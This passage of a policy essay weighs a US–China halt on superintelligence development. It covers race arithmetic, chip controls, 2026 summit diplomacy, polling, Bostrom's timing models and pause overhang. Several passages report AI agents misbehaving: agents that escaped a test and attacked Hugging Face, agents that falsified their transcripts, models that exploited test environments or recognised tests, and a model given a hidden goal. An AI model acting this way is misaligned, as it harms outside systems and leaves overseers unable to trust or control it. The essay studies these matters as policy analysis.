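An example with invented numbers shows how the two questions interact. Suppose an American president scores an obedient American superintelligence at 100, an obedient Chinese one at −100 and a world without superintelligence at 0. A misaligned superintelligence scores −1,000, whoever builds it. The United States has an 80% chance of winning a race. If *m* is the chance that the winner's system is misaligned, the expected score from racing is 60(1 − *m*) − 1,000*m*. If the United States stops alone, China is certain to win, and the expected score is −100(1 − *m*) − 1,000*m*.

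| Chance of misalignment (*m*) | Both race | United States stops alone | Both stop | Highest chance of successful Chinese cheating at which a joint halt still beats racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 39 | −118 | 0 | None |
| 10% | −46 | −190 | 0 | 24% |
| 20% | −152 | −280 | 0 | 54% |

A president who puts *m* below about 6% prefers to race, and no inspector can change that. At 10% the president wants a joint halt and could accept nearly a one-in-four chance that China would cheat and win. Stopping alone is always worse than racing here, so the danger of misalignment supports a joint halt much better than a unilateral one. (The example assumes that a slower race would be no safer, which is unfair to pacing.)

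China's calculation is different because it is behind. If its leaders score the outcomes the same way from their own side and think they have a one-in-five chance of winning, racing is worth less than 0 to them even when *m* is zero. They would then prefer a halt that everyone kept, whether or not they feared losing control. This improves the prospects for a treaty, but it also gives Americans a reason to be suspicious, since a country that is behind benefits when the leader slows down.

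### The American case for staying ahead

The strongest American objection to an agreement is that superintelligence might obey its owner, and the first state to have it might then be able to disarm its rivals. If that state were China, the Chinese Communist Party could use it to make its rule permanent at home and impose its will abroad, and nobody could vote the party out.

An agreement would also constrain the two countries unequally. American companies have employees who talk to reporters and shareholders who sue, and Congress can demand their documents, so a secret American project would be fairly likely to leak. China's government controls its press and courts and could hide a project more easily. A careful American president might therefore want a halt in principle but still refuse to sign an agreement.

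Even Amodei, the best-known advocate of slowing down, accepts much of this. In his November essay, he rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

The objection depends on the size of the American lead. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Hassabis said the same month that Chinese companies might be only months behind. These estimates compare released models, so the true lead may be longer if American companies have stronger systems they haven't released.

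If China keeps moving at the present American pace, it catches up once the total American delay equals the lead.

| American pace during the slowdown | China catches up after, if the lead is 4 months | 7 months | 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of the present pace | 16 months | 28 months | 56 months |
| 50% | 8 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| Full stop | 4 months | 7 months | 14 months |

A seven-month lead is easily long enough for Anthropic's six-week delay, but not for the extra year or two that Amodei wants before models reach critical levels of capability. His plan therefore requires a longer lead or Chinese cooperation, and he is asking for both.

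A lead of a given length also matters more when AI is improving quickly. With METR's measure of task length doubling every 3.6 months, a model seven months behind can handle tasks only about a quarter as long as the leading model can. The lead is then more valuable to whoever holds it, and a president would be harder to persuade to give it up.

### What chip controls and copying do to the lead

The United States tries to preserve its lead by restricting the chips that Chinese companies can buy. Fewer chips mean smaller training runs, fewer experiments and fewer AI agents doing research. Having fewer agents becomes a bigger handicap as they take over more of the work. On 20 November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve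 humans, Bessent says* (2026). Four days earlier the Commerce Department had tightened the rules, including those on foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

Bessent also noted that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to develop its own chips. He thought it was "probably many years behind" in that effort. If he is right, the controls could preserve the American lead for some time. But they also give China a strong reason to build a chip industry that the United States can't cut off.

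Distillation reduces the lead. A company asks a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which is much cheaper than discovering everything again. The Next Web reported that in September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. One American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

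This disagreement affects the case against slowing down, though neither side usually mentions it. If Chinese companies depend mainly on copying American models, they will struggle to pass the Americans, because they will run out of better models to copy. An American slowdown would then have a smaller downside than the table suggests, and an official who blames copying for most of China's progress has less reason to expect China to pull ahead if the Americans stop. The objection to slowing down is stronger if distillation is a minor factor, because China could keep advancing without American models.

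Export controls also conflict with cooperation. Amodei wants the United States to seek agreement with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". A Chinese official could see this as a request to accept second place permanently. A more attractive offer would let China buy better chips for data centres open to inspectors, but the United States would have to believe that it could withdraw the offer if China expelled the inspectors.

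### The reply that nobody wins

Supporters of a halt answer that an American lead is worth little if the United States cannot control the AI it builds. They argue that a misaligned superintelligence would be as dangerous to China as to the United States, whichever country built it, so each government should want the other to stop and be willing to stop too.

That is a good reply to anyone who thinks misalignment is likely. It is less convincing to someone who thinks misalignment is unlikely, or that American companies would handle misalignment better than Chinese ones. The AI Safety Index gives the second view some support, since it ranked its three Chinese companies well below Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though a company could be more careful than DeepSeek and still not be careful enough.

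The American lead could also make a joint halt safer for the United States. If both countries stopped and the Chinese government cheated, it would have to make up seven months, in secret and with fewer chips, before it had anything stronger than what the Americans already had. That would give spies and inspectors more time to notice. This margin would shrink as training methods improved, so the argument supports a halt of a few years better than one of decades.

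### China's proposals and its own rules

China's government has never proposed a halt. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI to remain under human control and for all countries to have an equal right to develop it. In July 2025 China published an action plan for global AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which it hoped to base in Shanghai. Both proposals combine safety with access to AI for poorer countries. China also regularly objects to American limits on chip exports.

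On some subjects, Chinese developers face more binding rules at home than American developers. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow content and data rules, and many must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated material. However, the 2023 measures do not cover research that a company keeps from the public, so they would not stop a dangerous model during training. A safety framework published in 2025 does discuss AI escaping human control, but it is voluntary.

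The same government is promoting AI vigorously. A State Council plan from August 2025 aims for AI agents and similar products to reach more than 70% of their potential use by 2027. China could still agree to limit the most advanced training while spreading existing tools through its economy, but nothing in the plan suggests that it is preparing to stop developing AI.

Chinese scholars have been sceptical of American calls for restraint. The Fudan University analysis of Anthropic's June proposal concludes that no state is inclined to limit its own capabilities voluntarily. It adds that AI may pass through several generations while diplomats negotiate, and that American companies are moving more of their work onto classified military networks, where foreign inspectors would be unlikely to get access.

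The Fudan researchers also question whether Anthropic is neutral. The company refuses to let the US government use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, but this restriction does not protect foreigners. The researchers cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic sent six engineers to the National Security Agency to help it use Mythos and design offensive cyber operations. A Chinese official has an obvious reason to distrust a request for restraint from a company that does this work. But the researchers go too far when they treat national rivalry as almost decisive, since the Soviet Union and the United States were rivals when they agreed to destroy their intermediate-range missiles.

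Writers in the Chinese press disagree about cooperation. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin, a Chinese business outlet, on 24 November that the US and Chinese governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. This is a more modest proposal than a halt, but it would fit China's existing rules on public services better than a ban on training.

### From "hoax" to "minimum guardrails"

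On 14 September 2026, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. A day later, CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cited an expert who thought getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

World leaders discussed the subject at the United Nations the following week. On 21 September, the UN's scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", according to Aguirre's *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute (2026). That day Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. On 22 September Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Altman, Amodei and Hugging Face's Delangue briefed the Security Council on 23 September.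 They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents, all much weaker measures than a halt.

Chinese President Xi Jinping was in Washington on a state visit by then, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) had reported preparatory talks between officials. But on the morning of the main meeting, 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi's remarks did not fully support Trump's claim about China. He said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported. China's account of the talks added that they could jointly prevent its misuse, according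 to Stan (2026) in *‘Always under human control’*.

On 26 September the US and Chinese governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI, with another round due in November. Wu (2026) noted in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs and that the Chinese statement was light on details. The name for the technology was also unsettled. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. But the English version of the Chinese government's statement, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it "AI" throughout the passage on the new dialogue.

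The incident channel could still be very useful. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese bank instead, Beijing might have taken this for an American cyberattack and retaliated. The US government could have used the channel to explain quickly that a company had lost control of a test. But it can pass on only what it knows, and OpenAI took nine days from the start of the intrusion to realise that its own agents were responsible. The channel therefore needs domestic laws that make companies report escapes promptly.

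A hotline also doesn't help if one side refuses to talk. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963 but did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972. The new channel resembles an early step in MIRI's path to a treaty, but governments could stop there.

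Trump's tone softened during the autumn. On 4 October he announced an AI task force. Reuters reported that in early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bessent said at a dinner in New York that he hoped the two countries would build a channel for reporting risks and compare their standards for testing models, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026).

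Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). That day he also told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Bessent then announced that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions. This extends a November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

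| Date in 2026 | Step | What it obliges anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September | Declaration by 22 countries on human control | A political commitment, without the force of a treaty |
| 26 September | US–China dialogue and incident channel | Meet again and set up the channel; AI development is unaffected |
| 16 November | Tighter US chip restrictions | Companies must obey them by law |
| 19 November | "Minimum guardrails" | Nothing until the two governments define them |
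| 20 November | Bessent's account of the military understanding | Keep humans involved in major operations; he described no way to check |

The only step here with legal force intensified the rivalry. Bessent also said that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition in AI, and that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump's administration has therefore moved from denying the danger to accepting some precautions, but it still regards the lead as a form of safety. It has not yet decided that it wants a halt, so better inspections alone would not persuade it to agree to one.

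The next chance for something firmer is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet again (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). An analyst Ng quotes thinks the two sides may prefer to start with easier subjects such as farm trade, because early results build trust. That is sensible diplomacy, but AI may advance a long way before the talks get to it.

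### A Democratic Congress and a Republican president

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections and will take control in January 2027. AI was a newly prominent issue, though Transformer judged that it decided few races outside some local contests. Campaign groups backed by the AI industry did poorly, and those favouring safety rules did well. Politicians in both parties will probably notice that candidates could oppose industry-funded groups and still win.

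The new Congress can hold hearings, subpoena companies and pass stricter laws, but Trump can veto those laws, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Congress has even less power over a treaty, because only the president can negotiate one. Two-thirds of the Senate, or 67 senators if all vote, must then approve it. The election therefore made national regulation more likely, but it did little to make an international halt more likely before the next president takes office in January 2029, unless Trump changes his mind again. A Republican president who wanted a treaty might find 67 votes more easily than a Democrat would.

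### Countries without frontier developers

Most countries have no frontier developer and so no lead to lose. They would still suffer if someone built a misaligned superintelligence, or if one great power used an obedient one against them. A halt is therefore more attractive to them than to the United States, which may explain why the United States has been slower to define a guardrail than Finland and Norway were to sign a declaration. A halt would still deprive these countries of some future medicines and economic growth, and those that have invested heavily in data centres, such as the United Arab Emirates, would lose more.

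The Netherlands and South Korea could use their place in the chip supply chain to slow both the United States and China, by refusing to supply new frontier data centres. But they depend on American protection and would risk American retaliation, so they seem unlikely to try this without at least quiet approval from Washington.

Aguirre wants every country to license AI companies, halt recursive self-improvement and bar companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements from its market. The European Union can already bar such companies from its market, but that would not stop a foreign company from training a model for its own use.

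### What the public would accept

Polls in the United States and Britain have generally found majorities for slowing or restricting AI, although the size of the majority depends on the question.

| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | A six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, after a mention of the technology leaders who had called for it | 69% in favour, 13% against |
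| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 US adults | A pause on some AI research, with a neutral answer available | 51% in favour, 25% against |
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov, July 2023 | 1,001 US voters | Whether to slow AI development down or speed it up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Outlawing AI smarter than humans | 60% in favour |
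| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Keep safety and data rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% keep the rules, 9% go faster |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Whether and when to develop superhuman AI | 64% not until proven safe, or never |

Support for much the same pause differed by 18 points between the two polls from April 2023. The first named prominent supporters, which probably raised support, and the second offered a neutral option that undecided people could choose. "Slow down" also attracts more support than a ban, partly because people can agree to it without deciding how much they would give up. Campaigners for AI safety commissioned several of these polls, but Gallup's result makes it hard to attribute the overall pattern to their sponsorship.

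Respondents to the polls in the table were not asked whether they would still want a halt if China continued developing AI. In the same Gallup survey, 79% of Americans thought it important for their country to have more advanced AI than others. Many people evidently want both safety rules and the lead, so politicians could accurately cite the survey in support of either. All these polls predate the attack on Hugging Face, which may have changed opinions.

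Chinese people seem much more enthusiastic about AI than Americans. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of respondents in China expected AI products to do more good than harm, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos did not ask about superintelligence, and its Chinese respondents were probably more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. Still, Xi Jinping faces little visible public pressure to stop AI development, and he would not have to win an election if he decided to stop it.

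## What would delay cost, and could it make matters worse?

Polls on slowing AI seldom ask people what they would give up. The greatest loss might be in medicine. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, more advanced AI would have saved some of the people who die during a pause. Opponents also argue that a pause might not make AI safer, because research could move to places that take less care, or advance suddenly when the pause ended.

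### What would people lose?

People could keep using today's AI during a halt to frontier training. MIRI's draft agreement lets companies keep running existing models and allows work on specialised ones, some of which already help doctors. In a Swedish breast-screening trial of 80,000 women, published in 2023, radiologists using AI found 20% more cancers than those working without it, and had 44% fewer scans to read.

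Much scientific AI would also fall below the draft's limits. By one estimate, AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, so anyone could train a comparable model without permission. ESM3, a larger protein model from 2024, took slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP and would need an exemption.

Businesses would also keep learning to use existing models. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that generative AI could raise world output by 7% over ten years. A year later, the economist Daron Acemoglu expected it to raise American productivity by less than 1% over a similar period. Both were writing about much weaker models than today's, and most of the gains they described would come from wider use of tools that a halt would still allow. If more capable systems could add another 7%, that would be worth about $8 trillion a year, or $1,000 for each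 person alive.

The evidence for what future systems would add is much weaker, because nobody can run a trial of systems that don't exist. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, and a better AI might choose more of the ones that work. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) expects superintelligence to cure all diseases and reverse ageing. But he doubts that systems just short of it would quickly reduce deaths, because new treatments need long trials and then take years to reach most of the world. Tuberculosis still kills more than a million people each year, although existing drugs can usually cure it.

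Even if slow trials mean that every cure takes ten years to reach patients, a one-year pause still delays each cure by a year, unless ordinary medical research would have found it first. A pause would do far more harm if inspectors could not tell training from ordinary use and governments had to switch the chips off, because people would then also lose the AI tools they already have.

### How much safety would justify a year's delay?

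About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, roughly the number caused by heart disease, strokes and cancer. A year's delay would then lead to 30 million more deaths. Human extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people alive. The delay would save as many lives as it loses, in expectation, if it lowered the chance of extinction by 30 million ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 0.37 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.63%.

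| What one counts | Loss from a year's delay | Loss from extinction | Break-even fall in the chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives, if AI prevents half of deaths | 30 million | 8.2 billion | 0.37 points |
| Lives, if AI prevents a tenth of deaths | 6 million | 8.2 billion | 0.07 points |
| Years of life, if each person saved gains 15 years | 450 million | 328 billion | 0.14 points |
| Years of life, if AI also cures ageing | 42 billion | 11.5 trillion | 0.37 points |
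| Lives, including 100 billion people not yet born | 30 million | 108 billion | 0.03 points |

If lifespans stay as they are, counting years of life favours delay, because many of the people whom medicine saves are old, whereas extinction would take about 40 years from the average person. But if AI cured ageing, each person saved might live another 1,400 years, which is Bostrom's estimate of life expectancy if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Extinction would destroy those long lives too, so the answer returns to 0.37 points.

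Whether a delay can reduce the risk that much depends on how dangerous AI is to begin with. The next table shows the share of the original risk that a delay would have to remove, if we count lives and assume that AI would prevent half of deaths.

| Length of delay | Lives lost | If the risk is 2% | If it is 10% | If it is 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 30 million | 18% | 4% | 1.5% |
| 2 years | 60 million | 37% | 7% | 3% |
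| 10 years | 300 million | More than all of it | 37% | 15% |
| 20 years | 600 million | More than all of it | 73% | 29% |

People who agree on the arithmetic can still disagree about the policy if they estimate the risk differently. Someone who puts the risk at 10% or more should accept a year or two of delay even if it helps only slightly, but someone who puts it at 2% should reject a ten-year halt, however well researchers use the time, unless they give weight to future generations.

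The same method can check proposals to regulate risk directly. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the example of requiring companies to incur "less than 1% existential risk per month". If existential risk here means extinction, a company at that limit would cause 82 million expected deaths a month, while having advanced AI a month earlier would save 2.5 million people. Over a year the risk would add up to about 11%, so the limit would have to be much lower to be worth having.

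Delay also leaves people exposed to other dangers that an aligned superintelligence might remove, such as engineered pandemics. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks combined. If those other risks together carried a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, a ten-year delay would add about one percentage point of extinction risk, which safety research would also have to make up for.

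### Bostrom's case for speed

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, since everyone alive today will die without it. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, if it does not kill them. If the chance of extinction is *x*, building it at once gives an average of 1,400 × (1 − *x*) years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%.

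This model compares building superintelligence now with never building it, but most supporters of a halt want to build it later. Bostrom's next model therefore lets safety research reduce the risk over time. Call the yearly death rate *m*₀ before superintelligence (1/40) and *m*₁ afterwards (1/1,400). If the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at a continuous rate *r*, the best time to wait is:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

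If the formula gives a negative number, launching immediately is optimal in the model. The results below are from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, except the figure of 31.4 years, which is calculated from the formula because the paper's table misprints it as 14.3.

| Share of remaining risk that research removes each year | Risk now 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 31.4 years |
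| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

If the risk is 20% and research reduces it by a tenth each year, waiting for a year would cut it by two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die in that year, and four-fifths of them would otherwise have lived very long lives. The gain and the loss are almost equal, so the best wait is short. Waiting is pointless when research is very slow, unless the risk is very high, and a long wait is unnecessary when research is very fast.

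The length of the wait depends heavily on the assumed death rate. A rate of 1/40 would mean 205 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number, because in the model, a child and a 90-year-old are equally likely to die. With the real rate of about 0.73%, the same formula gives a wait of nearly 12 years in the 20% example, instead of eight months. That is somewhat too long, since the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, but the wait would still be years rather than months. The case for haste is therefore weaker than it looks, even for someone who shares all of Bostrom's moral assumptions.

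Bostrom's more detailed models assume that safety research will go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In most versions, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for another year, and slowly after that. The best plan is often to finish the system quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years before deploying it, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But those rates are guesses, and the plan assumes that an undeployed system is reasonably safe to keep and study, though July's attack on Hugging Face came mostly from an unreleased model.

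The paper surprised people who knew Bostrom's earlier work. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) calculated that each second of delay in settling nearby galaxies loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives, but he still concluded that safety should come before speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By that reasoning, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one in a billion.

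The two papers reach opposite conclusions mainly because the 2003 argument gives weight to everyone who might ever live, while the 2026 paper considers only people alive now. Bostrom noted in 2003 that concern for existing people alone would favour speed. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue that this narrower view is correct.

Bostrom's critics think that taking the narrower view settles the answer in advance. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom ignores what people want. Many care whether humanity continues after they die, and few would accept a large chance of dying in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Häggström also points out that Bostrom does not discuss consent, and proposes that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.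 Bostrom told another critic that voters and governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. That is true, but they may still care whether there is a next generation.

*The standard case for delaying AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, challenges the 2003 argument. If AI systems replaced humanity, they might build a civilisation of their own, so the universe would not be empty. The loss would then fall mostly on people alive today, who also have the most to gain from faster medical progress. This reasoning depends on those systems being conscious and having lives worth living. The essay recommends suspending judgment about whether their civilisation would be better or worse than ours. It would be reckless to accept a higher risk of extinction based on something so uncertain.

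### Could a pause make AI more dangerous?

During a pause, chips and methods could keep improving while nobody used them for a large training run. Suppose that each year the supply of chips doubles and training methods become three times as efficient. After a three-year pause, a developer's next training run could use 2³ × 3³ = 216 times as much effective compute as its last. Without the pause, the developer would have trained several generations of models in between, and each would have given researchers a chance to find problems. Slower companies would also have time to catch up during the pause, so more companies would be racing when it ended.

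But developers who never paused would reach the same amount of effective compute at least as soon. The extra danger comes from the sudden jump, which governments could prevent by capping chip production and then raising the training limit gradually. If they let the limit triple every six months, a 216-fold increase would take about two and a half years. This works only if governments are still in control when the pause ends, so overhang is a serious problem for a pause with a fixed end date, or for a halt that collapses because a major country leaves.

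Research might also move to less careful or more secretive developers. Bostrom warns that an exemption for national security would push the work into the military, where outsiders would see less of it. In a comment under *AI pause will likely backfire*, the essay's author predicts that supporters will fail to get enough countries to join and end up with either an inadequate coalition or no pause.

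Another invented example shows how far a pause could shift the lead towards a careless developer and still reduce risk. Suppose a careful developer has a 90% chance of building superintelligence first, with a 10% risk of catastrophe, and a careless one has a 10% chance, with a 40% risk. The total risk is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 13%. If a pause halves the careful developer's risk to 5%, it lowers the total risk as long as the careless developer's chance of finishing first stays below about 23%. If the pause pushes that chance any higher, it does harm.

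Governments could avoid the worst of this by starting the pause only once every country with large numbers of advanced chips had joined. Bostrom himself sees some promise in a short agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle. A leading company could also use part of its lead to work on safety, and that delay would end when a rival caught up. Neither the agreement nor the company's delay would provide decades of extra time.

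A halt could slow safety research too, because some problems appear only in capable models. Earlier models could not have organised anything like July's attack. Critics of the backfire essay doubted that alignment research needs larger models, and their case is stronger now that existing models provide so much to study. Researchers often deliberately train small flaws into a model to test whether their methods can find them, which usually takes little compute. Funding could be a bigger obstacle, because developers pay for much of today's safety research out of sales and investment. If a halt reduced that funding, governments would have to replace it.

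A halt that never ended would do the most lasting harm. Bostrom compares the people in charge to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Whenever the restart date arrived, waiting a little longer would seem safer. He thinks competition would usually prevent endless delay, but a single international body with wide discretion might keep extending the halt indefinitely. Past restrictions have varied widely in length. In 1974 biologists suspended some experiments that combined DNA from different species, and most of these resumed under safety rules within about two years. The American ban on civil supersonic flight over land, imposed in 1973, lasted more than half a century.

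Concern for future generations does not automatically favour a halt. Bostrom's 2003 definition of existential risk includes anything that permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential, which a permanent halt could do. If a halt lowered the chance of extinction by five percentage points but had a 5% chance of becoming permanent, the two effects might cancel out. In practice, extinction is irreversible, but a later generation could usually lift a ban unless a government was strong enough to prevent people from ever changing their minds.

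The Internet Governance Project raises a related fear, that an effective pause would require "systematic surveillance and control" of computing worldwide. This is exaggerated for a short halt, since MIRI's draft begins with clusters of more than 16 advanced chips, not ordinary computers. The fear becomes more realistic over decades, as better methods let people do dangerous work with less hardware. Member countries could reduce the risk of repression by publishing the rules, letting independent courts hear appeals and making intrusive powers expire unless renewed every few years. Those safeguards would be weakest in countries without independent courts.

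### What would researchers do with the time?

Amodei thought the models of 2023 were too weak to justify a pause to study them, but he calls current ones "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and wants an extra year or two to learn from them. Recent results partly support him, since Anthropic's newest model exploits weaknesses in test environments far less often than an earlier one did. But models increasingly identify situations as possible tests, and experts disagree about how much of a model's inner workings they understand. Researchers are reducing the bad behaviour they can measure faster than they are learning whether the remaining behaviour is safe.

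Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small will take many years, not just one or two, even if AI speeds up safety research, and will probably require an international agreement. He also estimates the delays that Amodei's measures would cause. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei suggests for a law would delay full automation by about two months, and would delay AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Postponing a pretraining run for six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue.

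These figures come from a forecasting model that predicts very rapid progress, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. But if they are even roughly right, the waiting period would give much less than the year or two that Amodei wants, and his proposed law would also need a strong limit on capabilities. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows down slightly when he ought to stop. If six more generations of models separated the start of recursive self-improvement from a dangerous system, as Häggström supposes, 14-day waits would total 84 days.

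Alignment could take much longer than any of these delays. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, a LessWrong post, raises the possibility that it needs 10 to 30 years of research in which each step depends on the one before, so hiring more people would not help much. In the discussion, one participant thinks 15% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that this is true, and that even 15% makes racing look crazy. Another puts the chance at about 5% and says that even 50% would hardly change their strategy, because they care more about cutting the risk from 40% to 20% than about making it very small.

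By the break-even table, a 20-year halt must lower the risk of extinction by 7.3 percentage points to justify the loss of 600 million lives. Suppose that if alignment takes decades of research, building superintelligence without that research would mean extinction, and that 20 years would be enough to solve alignment. The halt would then lower the risk by 15 points on the first of those two estimates, which is enough to justify it, and by 5 points on the second, which is not. Few people could honestly claim to know which estimate is closer, but giving any real weight to future generations would make the halt worthwhile on both.

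Automated alignment research could shorten the delay. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, written by an Anthropic employee in a personal capacity, argues that safety research needs time and that AI could help with it a great deal. AI is well suited to some of this work. In 2025 Anthropic trained a hidden goal into a model, and three of the four human teams asked to find it succeeded. An AI agent later found the goal in the same model in 13% of its attempts, or 42% when another agent combined the findings of many attempts. Today's agents are far more capable and can run thousands of such investigations at once.

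Choosing what to investigate is harder to automate, as METR found when models designed evaluations that its staff judged useless. People also have to trust the results. A misaligned agent might overlook faults in its successor or falsely report success, and some of July's agents falsified entries in their transcripts. Human researchers would therefore have to check the most important findings, which could take up much of the time that automation saved.

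A halt would let companies move their AI agents from building stronger models to making existing ones safer. But the two kinds of research use many of the same skills and computers, and a method that makes a model follow instructions better may also make it more useful for designing its successor. The AI Futures Project notes that auditors would have to recognise when companies were using AI to automate AI research. Under a halt, auditors would also have to tell which of that research was for safety, probably by reading the agents' instructions and sampling their work.
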